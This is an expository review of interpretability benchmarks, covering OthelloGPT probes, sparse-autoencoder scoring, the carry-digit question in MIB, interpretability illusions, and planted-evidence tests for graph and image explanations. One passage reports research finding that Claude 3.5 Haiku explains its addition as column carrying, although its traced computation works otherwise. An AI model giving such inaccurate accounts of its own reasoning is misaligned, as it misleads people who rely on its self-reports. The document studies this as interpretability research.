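If the network first computed the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the reverse. They still found this when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut. But it still uses the board, because edits after move 30 still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for no edit.

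In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) studied how the network works out the board and the moves, and found signs of many rules that each cover a small area and are usually but not always right. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". This is a reasonable guess because the player who has just moved may have captured the discs next to the new one. When the guess is wrong, later layers correct it.

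The network also seems to choose moves in terms of "mine" and "theirs". Othello has 1,036 local patterns that make some move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's discs at the far end. For about three quarters of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern almost without error, either alone or along with others that permit the same move. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect may be small because several neurons support each move. In the final layer, switching off pattern neurons raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, so those neurons seem to make legal moves less likely. Lin and colleagues suspect that this helps the network give all legal moves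 equal probability.

They call the "bag of heuristics" their best guess and don't rule out a simpler algorithm alongside it. One reader replied to the post that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of local checks if it ran them all at once. The objection is persuasive for the choice of moves, since checking 1,036 patterns correctly finds every legal move, but less so for the rule about A4, which sometimes gives the wrong answer.

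At any point in a game, some discs have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained their own Othello network and found that linear probes read the squares under these discs less accurately than the squares that matter, and that the gap grows in deeper layers. They then traced which parts of the training signal had produced each representation, and found that predicting the next move contributed nothing measurable for the irrelevant squares. The network learned them anyway, because later predictions use them and because the same weights process every position in the game. "E5 is mine" can therefore describe something the network uses to predict the next move in one position, but represents without using for that purpose in another.

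A network trained on human championship games tracks the board less reliably than one trained on random games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues in which the championship-trained network predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders against the board

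Because researchers could read the board so reliably, it became an attractive standard for evaluating other methods. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used it to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which produce thousands of unlabeled features. They trained over 500 autoencoders on the Othello network and over 500 on a similar chess network.

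Their answer key is a list of yes-or-no properties of the board. For Othello, it has 128 properties, one for a black disc and one for a white disc on each square. For chess, it has 768, such as "there is a white knight on f3", plus strategic properties that the researchers chose themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned.

They use two measures. For *coverage*, they treat each feature as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. For each property, they find the feature that detects it best, as measured by F1, and average these best scores over all properties. For *board reconstruction*, they first look for features that are almost never wrong about a property, meaning that the property holds at least 95% of the times the feature is on. They then rebuild the board in new games from those features alone and score the result, again with F1. These were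 the best results for the piece-on-square properties:

| Game and measure | Autoencoder, random network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The benchmark detects differences that the usual measures miss. Doubling the number of features improved both new scores but did not change the older ones, which measure how few features are active and how well the network runs on the autoencoder's output.

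Karvonen and colleagues knew about the problem with colours and avoided it by using only positions in which white is about to move. "White" and "mine" then mean the same thing, so the benchmark can't be used to determine which of the two a feature tracks. If they had kept the colour labels and used both players' turns, the results would have been misleading. Suppose E5 is black in a quarter of positions, white in a quarter and empty in half, regardless of whose turn it is. A feature that detects "E5 is mine" perfectly, if used to predict "E5 is black", would be right only half the times it is on and would miss half the black discs, for an F1 of 0.5. A cruder feature that detects any disc on E5 would score higher, at 0.67.

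#### What an unlisted feature scores

Coverage is computed by finding the feature that best matches each entry in the list. A feature that matches no entry adds nothing to the score, even if the network relies on it. "E5 is empty" is such a feature, because the Othello list contains only discs. A feature that perfectly detects when a square is empty has an F1 of zero for both of that square's listed properties, although the erasing experiment shows that the network uses this information.

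A feature can also get partial credit for the wrong reason. Nanda and colleagues found that the network records which discs the last move flipped. When they removed this record for one disc, the network's predictions moved closer to those expected if the disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit. A disc that has just flipped normally belongs to the player who has just moved, so it is "theirs". If a fifth of the "theirs" discs on E5 have just flipped, every disc that a perfect flip detector finds there is "theirs", but it finds only a fifth of them, so its F1 is 0.33. The detector then has no effect on coverage if any other feature does better. It does contribute to reconstruction, because it is never wrong, but only as evidence about who owns the disc.

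Features that detect a combination of squares, like neuron 1393, also reliably indicate the state of each square involved when they are active, but they are inactive most of the time. This may be why the Othello autoencoders reach 0.95 on reconstruction and only 0.52 on coverage. If so, coverage is low partly because it is measured on single squares while the network computes with combinations, and the autoencoders are better than their coverage score indicates.

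Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list depends on what they thought of and may leave out relevant features. Their measures also don't include an intervention, so a feature can get a perfect score for a property that the network stores but never uses. The effect of these gaps on the ranking of methods is covered in a later section.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes each neuron by a small decision tree over properties of the board. It judges the trees using probes for the board itself and for squares that have just flipped or just received a disc.

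### Illegal moves and overwritten cubes

Cao and colleagues compared eight types of sparse autoencoder on detecting illegal moves in Othello games, a task that doesn't need a list of board properties. They measured how far the Othello network's activations shift from each move to the next, and whether the shifts change around the suspect move. With the raw activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best autoencoder, the gated type, raised this to about 75%.

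The method needs no labels to make its predictions, but the result still depends on people's choice to call certain moves "illegal". The network trained only on legal games, so any illegal move is also unfamiliar, and the activations may respond to the unfamiliarity rather than to the broken rule. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's cubes of two sizes, with 24 and 54 coloured squares. Each network received the scrambled cube and then produced moves one at a time. It never received the cube's state after a move, so it had to keep track of that itself. Some networks were trained only to predict moves, while others were also explicitly trained to predict the colours after each move.

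To test whether a network uses its record of the cube, Gupta and colleagues overwrote all of it at once:

1. They trained a linear probe to read the colour of every square.
2. They chose a target cube that was equally far from being solved but shared no good next move with the current one.
3. In several of the later layers, they removed the probe directions for the current colours and added those for the target's colours, increasing the strength until the probe reported the target.
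4. They checked whether the network's top move was a good one for the target.

The second step makes this a demanding test. In Othello, flipping one disc leaves most legal moves unchanged, so even an unedited network gets much of the new list right. In this test, a network that was unaffected by the edit and kept playing well would never succeed, though one whose play was merely disrupted would sometimes succeed by luck. The small cube has nine possible moves, so a random choice would be right one time in nine if the target had a single good move.

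Edits succeeded more often in networks trained explicitly on the cube's state, for both cube sizes. Gupta and colleagues take this to suggest that those networks rely more on their record of the cube. But the probes for those networks were also more accurate, so the edits may have succeeded more often because they wrote the target state more accurately. A failed edit in one of the other networks could mean that the network doesn't use the colours or that the probe didn't find where it stores them.

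Even a successful edit doesn't settle whether colours are the right labels. On the small cube, each corner piece carries three of the 24 squares, and those three always move together. A network could store which piece is in each corner and how it is turned, and a linear probe could still read every colour from that. Overwriting all the colours with those of another real cube would then change the pieces too, so the next move would suit the target whether the network stores colours or pieces. Changing only one of a corner's three squares could help to distinguish the two, because a network that stores colours could represent the result, but no real piece would match it.

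## Addition in language models: is there a carry digit?

The Othello network held the information that researchers were looking for, and they only had to relabel it. Addition raises a more basic doubt, because language models may have no internal variable that corresponds to the carry digit people use.

To add 36 and 59 on paper, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. The tens column is then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95. The carry would be an ideal variable for testing interpretability methods if language models computed it, because it has only two values and changing it has a definite effect. With a carry of 0, the same procedure gives 85. But language models learn to add by predicting text, and that training doesn't require them to work column by column.

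### How MIB looks for the carry

Besides scoring circuits, Mueller and colleagues use MIB to score methods that locate single variables. For each task, they write a short program that a person might follow and pick one of its variables. A method must find the part of the language model's state that plays the same role. It may describe the state in new coordinates, for example by rotating the axes, as long as the change is reversible.

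MIB tests the method's result by replacing that part in a base run with the same part from a source run, and scores it by interchange intervention accuracy. In one example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so column addition with the source's carry gives 32 instead of 42. If the language model also answers 32 after the swap, the method gets a point.

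Half of the test pairs are random, like this one. The other half differ in the carry but are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, 17 + 75 = 92 is paired with 11 + 71 = 82. The numbers being added have the same tens digits, and both answers end in 2. The predicted answer after the swap is 82.

However, 82 is also the source's own answer. An edit that copies the whole answer from one run to the other would pass this test without touching a carry. It would fail on the random pair, where it gives 77 and the prediction is 32. If all the carry-changing pairs work like the published examples, we can calculate what two uninteresting edits would score:

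| Edit | Random pairs | Carry-changing pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | about 50% | 0% | about 25% |
| Copies the source's answer | about 0% | 100% | about 50% |

The edit with no effect gets half of the random pairs right because two random sums have the same carry about half the time.

The MIB paper defines the carry inconsistently. In its main text, the carry is 1 when the last digits of the two numbers add up to more than 10, while the appendix gives the correct threshold, more than 9. Under the first definition, the nine pairs of digits that add up to exactly 10, such as 4 and 6, would wrongly have no carry. This is probably a wording error that doesn't affect the software.

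### The scores

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the strongest of the original methods, learns a rotation of the state so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the predicted answer as often as possible. For the carry, it swaps 16 coordinates. Other methods learn which of the state's original numbers, or which features of a sparse autoencoder, to swap.

A score needs a baseline, and Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, supplied one by swapping random subspaces of the same size. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, and Llama-3.1 8B, from Meta:

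| Variable | Gemma, DAS | Gemma, random | Llama, DAS | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct option | 97% | 28% | 100% | 31% |
| Position of the correct option | 93% | 33% | 91% | 33% |
| Continent of a city | 85% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Language of a city | 70% | 55% | 70% | 57% |
| Country of a city | 67% | 51% | 64% | 51% |
| Carry | 35% | 26% | 65% | 26% |

The first two variables come from multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The next three come from prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of", where a method has to change one fact about a city without changing the others.

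Llama's score for the carry is about the same as its score for the country, but the baselines are very different. Half of the country questions are about another fact, so an edit that does nothing gets those right. DAS improves on the random subspace by 13 points for the country and 39 for the carry. The raw scores alone would not show that something in Llama responds to the carry test.

The variable DAS found in Llama is probably not a carry digit. When Mueller and colleagues looked at the carry-changing pairs separately, DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers, at the last position in the prompt, but it failed completely on random pairs. They conclude that the swap was probably transferring the answer's tens digit, which always changes along with the carry in the carry-changing pairs. The average score of 65% is consistent with these results. If the carry-changing pairs scored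 close to 100%, the random pairs would have scored about 30%, which is worse than making no edit.

The paper describes the Gemma results as at chance and says "There may be no 'carry-the-one' variable present in these models." "At chance" is slightly too strong, because two of the other methods reach 44% on Gemma, compared with 26% for a random subspace. But an edit could score higher than 44% by copying the answer.

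Muratore and Mathis found that different versions of the MIB paper give different scores for the carry. The scores above come from the latest version, whose results they could reproduce with the released software.

### How the models appear to add

Meanwhile, other researchers had been studying how language models add, without assuming that the models use the school method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, including Llama-3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered without written working, and Llama got 98% right.

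They found that the state for a number *a* contains a part that grows with *a* and several parts that repeat, like the hands of clocks with different periods. They describe it with nine numbers:

$$h_a \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\big]\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

Here *C* is a fitted matrix that turns the nine numbers into a state of the network, and each period *T* contributes one cosine and one sine. On the clock with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 are all at the same position, so this clock records the last digit. The straight part and the clocks together trace a kind of helix.

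To add two numbers on a clock, one adds their angles. For 36 + 59 this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | What the sum means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

On the clock with period 10, the hand passes the top once, at the point where a child would carry the 1. But a hand at 180° is in the same position whether or not it has already gone around, so this clock doesn't show whether there was a carry. The tens digit comes from the clock with period 100.

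In principle that last clock is enough for this sum, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so reading 95 from it requires an error below 1.8°. If another clock gives the last digit, the nearest alternatives are 85 and 105, and the reading can be off by almost 18°. A network with slightly noisy states can therefore read the sum more reliably by using both clocks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix mostly in GPT-J, an older open model. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the state the helix formula gives for the right one. This raised the model's raw score for the right answer by 7.2 points. Inserting the model's own full state for the right number raised it by 8.3, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable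 effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J's layers. The model copies the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position in the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, where any carry would have to occur. They suspect that it uses identities like cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other models, so Llama may use another method as well.

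In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues came to a less tidy view. They describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of partial rules held by individual neurons. One neuron might respond when the result falls in a certain range, and another when it leaves a certain remainder. No single neuron gives the answer, but the correct number gets support from many of them at once. The two studies disagree about whether to call this an algorithm. Their findings are easier to reconcile, since a neuron that responds to a remainder is what one would expect to see when looking at a clock one neuron at a time. (All four people who wrote *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* also worked on MIB, so the team that chose the carry as a target included people who had reason to doubt it.)

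The account closest to the school example comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They built a substitute for the model out of more readable features, followed which features influenced the answer, and checked parts of the picture by changing features in the original model. They found two paths running in parallel:

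1. One path works with approximate sizes. It combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" and arrives at a total of about 92.
2. The other path deals with last digits. A feature responds to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5, much as a person remembers an entry in an addition table.

The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. The answer requires both paths, but neither passes a carried 1 to the other.

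When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it solved an addition problem, it describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Anyone who used the model's explanation to label its internal state would therefore include a carry digit, as MIB does.

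The two accounts predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59 but doesn't make this error on 41 + 52, which has no carry. A model that combines a rough total with a last digit can get an answer ten too high or ten too low on either sum if its estimate is bad enough.

### What a low score can mean

These studies make it plausible that MIB's methods found no carry because there was none. The low scores alone can't establish this, because they would also be low if there were a carry and the methods missed it.

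The original methods could miss a carry digit because they examined each layer separately, at only two positions in the prompt, and looked only for linear directions. A model might spread the carry over several layers or, as Mueller and colleagues suggest, store it in a nonlinear form, for example by using different magnitudes instead of different directions. The model might also undo an edit to the carry. In the Othello network, a later layer sometimes restored a disc that researchers had flipped, and a language model that still has access to the 6 and the 9 could recompute the carry.

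Gemma has more use for something like a carry than Llama does, yet its scores are lower. Llama writes 95 as a single unit, but Gemma writes the 9 and then the 5, and the first digit depends on whether the ones add up to 10 or more. A rough total isn't enough to get that digit right for both 36 + 53 and 36 + 54, which give 89 and 90. Either Gemma gets the first digit some other way, or the methods fail to detect part of its computation.

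Better methods provide some indirect evidence. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. One team added a nonlinear step to the training of DAS. On Llama, a simple version of this raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, and for its language from 70% to 79%. For the carry it scored 65%, the same as DAS. If the carry were present but slightly too hard for DAS to find, one might have expected some improvement. This was one method on one model, so it is only slight evidence against that possibility.

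A more convincing control would run the same search on a network known to compute the carry. Muratore and Mathis cite Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers trained specifically on addition compute the carry explicitly. If DAS found the carry in those transformers but not in Llama, its failure on Llama would be much stronger evidence that Llama doesn't compute one. MIB includes a network with a known mechanism for testing circuits, but no such network for the carry.

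Scoring other labels would also help. MIB's program for addition includes the last digit of the answer as a variable, but the benchmark reports results only for the carry, so a method that found the last-digit path in a model would get no credit for it.

### How a high score can mislead

Even if a new method scored 95% on the carry, that would not show that the models carry, because there are at least two ways to get such a score without a carry.

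Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the first in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A simple case needs only two numbers in a network's state. The first is −1 when there is no carry and +1 when there is, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second affects the answer strongly but is 0 on every ordinary input, so it normally does nothing. Now take a base run without a carry and a source run with one, and try different swaps:

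| What the researcher swaps | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| The first number | +1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| The second number | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Both numbers | +1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Only their sum, keeping their difference | 0 | 1 | Changed |

DAS allows the last swap because the sum and the difference are the two axes rotated by 45 degrees. The base has a sum of −1 and a difference of −1. Replacing the sum with the source's +1 gives 0 and 1, which activates the second number. The edit takes information from a number that the network ignores and passes it through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Since DAS searches for whichever rotation changes the answers as predicted, it may well select this one. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in GPT-2 models.

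In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that even sensible explanations can meet it, so using it as a filter would discard good results along with bad ones. They also attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The two sides' positions ended up fairly close. The reply credits the original paper with advancing the field, and Geiger is an author of that paper's 2024 conference version.

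Both sides accept the arithmetic in the example but disagree about how often it matters. A researcher can check whether it matters in a particular case by looking for two signs. In the example, the edit sets the second number to a value it never has in ordinary use, and swapping both numbers together has no effect. The second sign is less useful for the carry, because swapping the complete state also brings along the rest of the other sum. The swap would therefore fail on most random pairs even if the model did use a carry.

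The second way to get a misleading score is to allow a more flexible description of the state. Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex descriptions will do better on the carry than straight directions have. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm.

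The example of 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 shows roughly how. Suppose the network adds correctly but never carries, and every sum leaves it in a slightly different state. A flexible mapping can identify the state for 17 + 25 and compute that the sum has a carry. When the researcher changes that carry to 0, the mapping can translate the result into the state the network normally has for 11 + 21. The network then answers 32, as the school method predicts, even though only the mapping computed a carry.

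Sutter and colleagues also showed this on language models with random weights, which can't do anything useful. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is Mary. Their mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about the nonlinear method in their competition and ask for more controls before anyone treats its features as the model's own.

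Researchers who look only for straight directions may miss a carry that the model stores in a curved form, but if they allow any mapping, they will find a carry everywhere. A reasonable compromise is to run the same mapping on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference between the two results, but Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

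Even without an inactive pathway or a clever mapping, an intervention can fail to show whether a model uses a carry or a rough total. In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an edit that lowered the rough total from 92 to 82 would change the answer from 95 to 85, which is also what removing the carry should do. Joshi and colleagues argue that, in general, an intervention narrows the possible explanations to a group that all predict the same results, but doesn't show which one is correct. To separate "carry" from "rough size", one would need an edit for which they predict different answers, such as lowering the rough total by twenty.

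Even a well-supported label may hold only for the kind of prompt used to find it. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions whose options were marked with capital letters. On these questions, swaps succeed about 90% of the time in Gemma. The same subspaces worked perfectly with lowercase letters. But when the base question used the digits 1 to 4, the model followed the swapped position only 45 to 49% of the time, although it answers such questions correctly 95% of the time without an edit. Gemma evidently has another way to choose an answer when the options are numbered.

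### Measuring the expected answer

In all of these tests, someone has to specify which answer a swap should produce. MIB computes that answer with a hand-written program. Muratore and Mathis propose specifying less by hand and measuring the rest from the model.

They replace the program with what they call a semantic program, which consists of a list of the answers the variable can produce and a rule for which answer a swap should give. For the carry, the list contains the sum with a carry and the sum without one, which are 95 and 85 for 36 + 59, and 87 and 77 for 30 + 47.

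The researcher then rescales the model's probabilities for the answers on the list so that they sum to 100%. If the model gives 77 a probability of 0.90 and 87 a probability of 0.05, then 77 gets 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, of the probability on the list. Under the rule for the carry, the base should take over the source's percentages, so after a swap the model should put about 95% of the listed probability for 36 + 59 on 85. The method searches for a subspace that has this effect, and it uses only straight directions because of the result by Sutter and colleagues.

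On MIB, this method does about as well as DAS given the same amount of training. For the carry digit, it reaches 46% on Gemma and 64% on Llama, which doesn't settle whether either model has one. Gemma often gives an answer that is neither of the two listed sums. At one layer, the method scores 46% when the model can give any answer, but 71% when only its preference between those two sums is counted.

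The carry task is also where the proposal saves the least work. To write the list, the researcher has to solve the sum and know how a carry would change it. The model supplies the probabilities, but a person still decides that the variable is worth ten. If a model works with a rough total, a subspace that shifts the total by ten would satisfy this program as well as it satisfies MIB's.

The benefit is clearer for questions that no short program can answer. Muratore and Mathis used 2,241 four-option school science questions, about 80% of which Gemma answers correctly. They trained some subspaces on the correct answers and others on the model's own probabilities, then swapped them between new questions. They wanted the model to answer the second question with whatever answer it had given to the first.

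When the model had been wrong about the first question, the subspaces trained on its own probabilities transferred its wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for those trained on the correct answers. This makes sense, because the swap is supposed to move what the model has stored, and a correct answer describes the question instead. The order reversed on MIB's official score, which checks swaps against correct answers and leaves out questions the model gets wrong. The subspaces trained on correct answers scored 71.5% and the others 70.0%, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs.

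## Graph and image benchmarks with planted evidence the model need not use

MIB scores methods against the answer that a hand-written program predicts. Many benchmarks for attribution methods similarly score them against planted evidence. Researchers put a pattern or object into each example, train a network to classify the examples, and mark the planted part as the correct explanation. A method scores well if it highlights that part.

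The score is meaningful only if the network uses the planted evidence. But training rewards correct classification, which a network can often achieve without that evidence. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph networks, acknowledges that it isn't always clear whether a model used the evidence in the answer key.

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it reasonable, and *faithful* if it matches what the model did. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) mentions image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, presumably because they partly rely on grass. A faithful heatmap for such a classifier would highlight the grass, even though people would find a heatmap of only the cow more plausible. A benchmark with planted evidence therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, unless someone has checked what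 the network uses.

### Three ways to recognise a house

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph network classifies graphs or nodes by repeatedly combining each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. In a popular test, researchers attach a "house" to a random graph. The house's five nodes and six edges form a square with a triangle on top.

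Call the roof R, the upper corners A and B, and the lower corners C and D. The edges are R–A, R–B, A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D. Suppose graphs in the other class contain a plain ring of five nodes instead. The house is the same ring with one extra edge, A–B. If the random part of the graph has no loops of its own, each of these three simplified networks classifies every graph correctly:

| The network answers "house" if it finds | Single edges whose removal changes the answer | F1 of those edges against the answer key | Answer after removing the whole house |
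|---|---|---|---|
| The triangle | R–A, R–B, A–B | 0.67 | "Ring" |
| The triangle or the square | A–B | 0.29 | "Ring" |
| No plain ring | A–B | 0.29 | "House" |

The first network uses only the three edges of the house's triangle, so a method that correctly reports those edges misses half of the answer key. A method that highlights the whole house gets a perfect score, even though half of the house's edges have no effect.

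The second network has redundant evidence, a triangle and a square that share only the edge A–B. Removing R–A leaves the square intact, and removing C–D leaves the triangle intact.

The third network does not detect houses. It might give "house" a fixed score of 1 and "ring" a score of 2 if the graph contains a plain ring and 0 otherwise. We can then delete the entire house without changing the answer. Removing only A–B changes it, because that leaves a plain ring.

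These networks are invented, but researchers have criticised real benchmarks too. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists the way researchers generate synthetic data among the common pitfalls in evaluating explanations of graph networks.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that comparing explanations with planted evidence can be misleading. If the network doesn't use the planted evidence, a faithful method can't find it, and the benchmark penalises the method for being right. The fixed score in the third network is an example of a bias term, which is one of the pitfalls they describe. Redundant evidence is another. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the rest of their argument:

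- **Trivial explanations.** A method can match the answer key without examining the network. Every node in the house is within two steps of every other, so if the task is to explain the classification of one node in the house, returning all nodes within two steps will include the whole house.
- **Weak networks.** If the network classifies poorly, a bad match with the answer key may be the network's fault.
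- **Misaligned architectures.** The network's design may force it to process nodes outside the pattern. Suppose it averages over neighbours, and a node has three neighbours in the pattern with value 1 and one outside with value 0. The average is 0.75 when it would otherwise be 1, so the outside node really does affect the result.

To avoid these problems, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, by Faber and colleagues, proposes three new tasks, named infection, community and saturation in its code. An infection task shows how a benchmark can make evidence hard to bypass. In one such task, one node is infected and the network has to predict how many steps away another node is. If only one shortest path connects them, information about the infection can arrive in that number of steps only along that path. Removing an edge from the path also changes the correct answer, which isn't true of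 most edges in the house. A network could still use a default answer for nodes that the infection can't reach, so those nodes would make poor test cases.

They used the new tasks to compare gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing parts of the input) and two methods designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists the accuracy of the networks they explained as 0.81 to 1.00. A network with an accuracy of 0.81 gets almost one prediction in five wrong, so choosing tasks carefully doesn't completely remove the problem of weak networks.

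*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that even randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover the ground-truth explanations in some older benchmarks. It introduces a graph generator intended to avoid such pitfalls, and reports that leading explanation methods fail when the correct explanation is large.

Some evidence suggests that the older answer keys still rank methods sensibly. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared them with a score that needs no answer key, based on whether removing the highlighted part changes the prediction and whether that part alone preserves it. The two scores were strongly correlated on three datasets, including one with house patterns. This is a good reason not to discard every result based on planted patterns, but it is weak evidence about networks that predict a class from a bias term.

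Faithfulness scores, the alternative, are not always reliable either. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that some graph networks that produce their own explanations can classify as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reached the label. Most existing measures of faithfulness can miss this. Planted patterns are still used, for example in a comparison of four methods for graph networks in cancer research by Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026).

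### Heatmaps and the object in the question

In image benchmarks, the planted evidence is usually an object, so an explanation method could score well by highlighting whatever stands out, without showing anything about the network. Arras and colleagues made this harder with CLEVR-XAI, in which the relevant object depends on the question asked about the image.

CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 images, each showing 3 to 10 computer-generated shapes on a grey surface. It includes 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparing or locating objects. A simple question might ask for the material of the tiny cyan sphere, and the answer key marks only that sphere's pixels. Arras and colleagues trained a network that combines the question with every pair of locations in the image. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored heatmaps only for correct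 answers.

The main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of a heatmap's total that falls inside the mask. If the values add up to 10 and those on the sphere add up to 8, the score is 0.8. A second measure selects the brightest pixels, as many as there are in the mask, and counts how many fall inside it. A heatmap with equal values everywhere would do badly on both. If the object covered 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels in the network's input, that heatmap's mass accuracy would be 0.06.

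These are the mass accuracies for seven of the methods on the simple questions:

| Method | Mask of the object in the question | Mask of all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

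Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output to the pixels, dividing the output score among the units in each layer according to their contributions. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. Grad-CAM uses a coarse map from a late layer, so it works poorly on small objects.

The ranking differs between the two columns. Integrated gradients is slightly ahead when the test is whether the heatmap falls on any object, but 0.14 behind when the test is whether it falls on the particular object. The ranking also depends on the mask for complex questions. More than one set of objects could count as relevant to these questions, so Arras and colleagues made several masks for each. Excitation backpropagation beats integrated gradients by 0.78 to 0.67 with the narrowest mask, but loses by 0.86 to 0.87 with one that includes every object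 considered on the way to the answer.

Arras and colleagues also used the masks to choose each method's settings, keeping those whose explanations best matched the object in the question. Integrated gradients, which starts from a blank image, scored 0.27 with a black image and 0.71 with a grey one close to the average colour of the images. If the masks don't show what the network uses, this procedure selects settings that make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

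Arras and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the network relies on the object in the question. To test this, they looked separately at questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores hardly changed, rising from 0.85 to 0.87 for the best method, and they took this as support for using the masks.

The check provides weaker support than it seems to, because it depends on the same heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to evaluate. A method that always highlighted the object in the question would pass the check regardless of what the network did. The network also has to find the tiny cyan sphere before answering a question about it, which may involve ruling out other objects. The paper acknowledges that the network could use shadows, which are outside the masks, to answer questions about shape.

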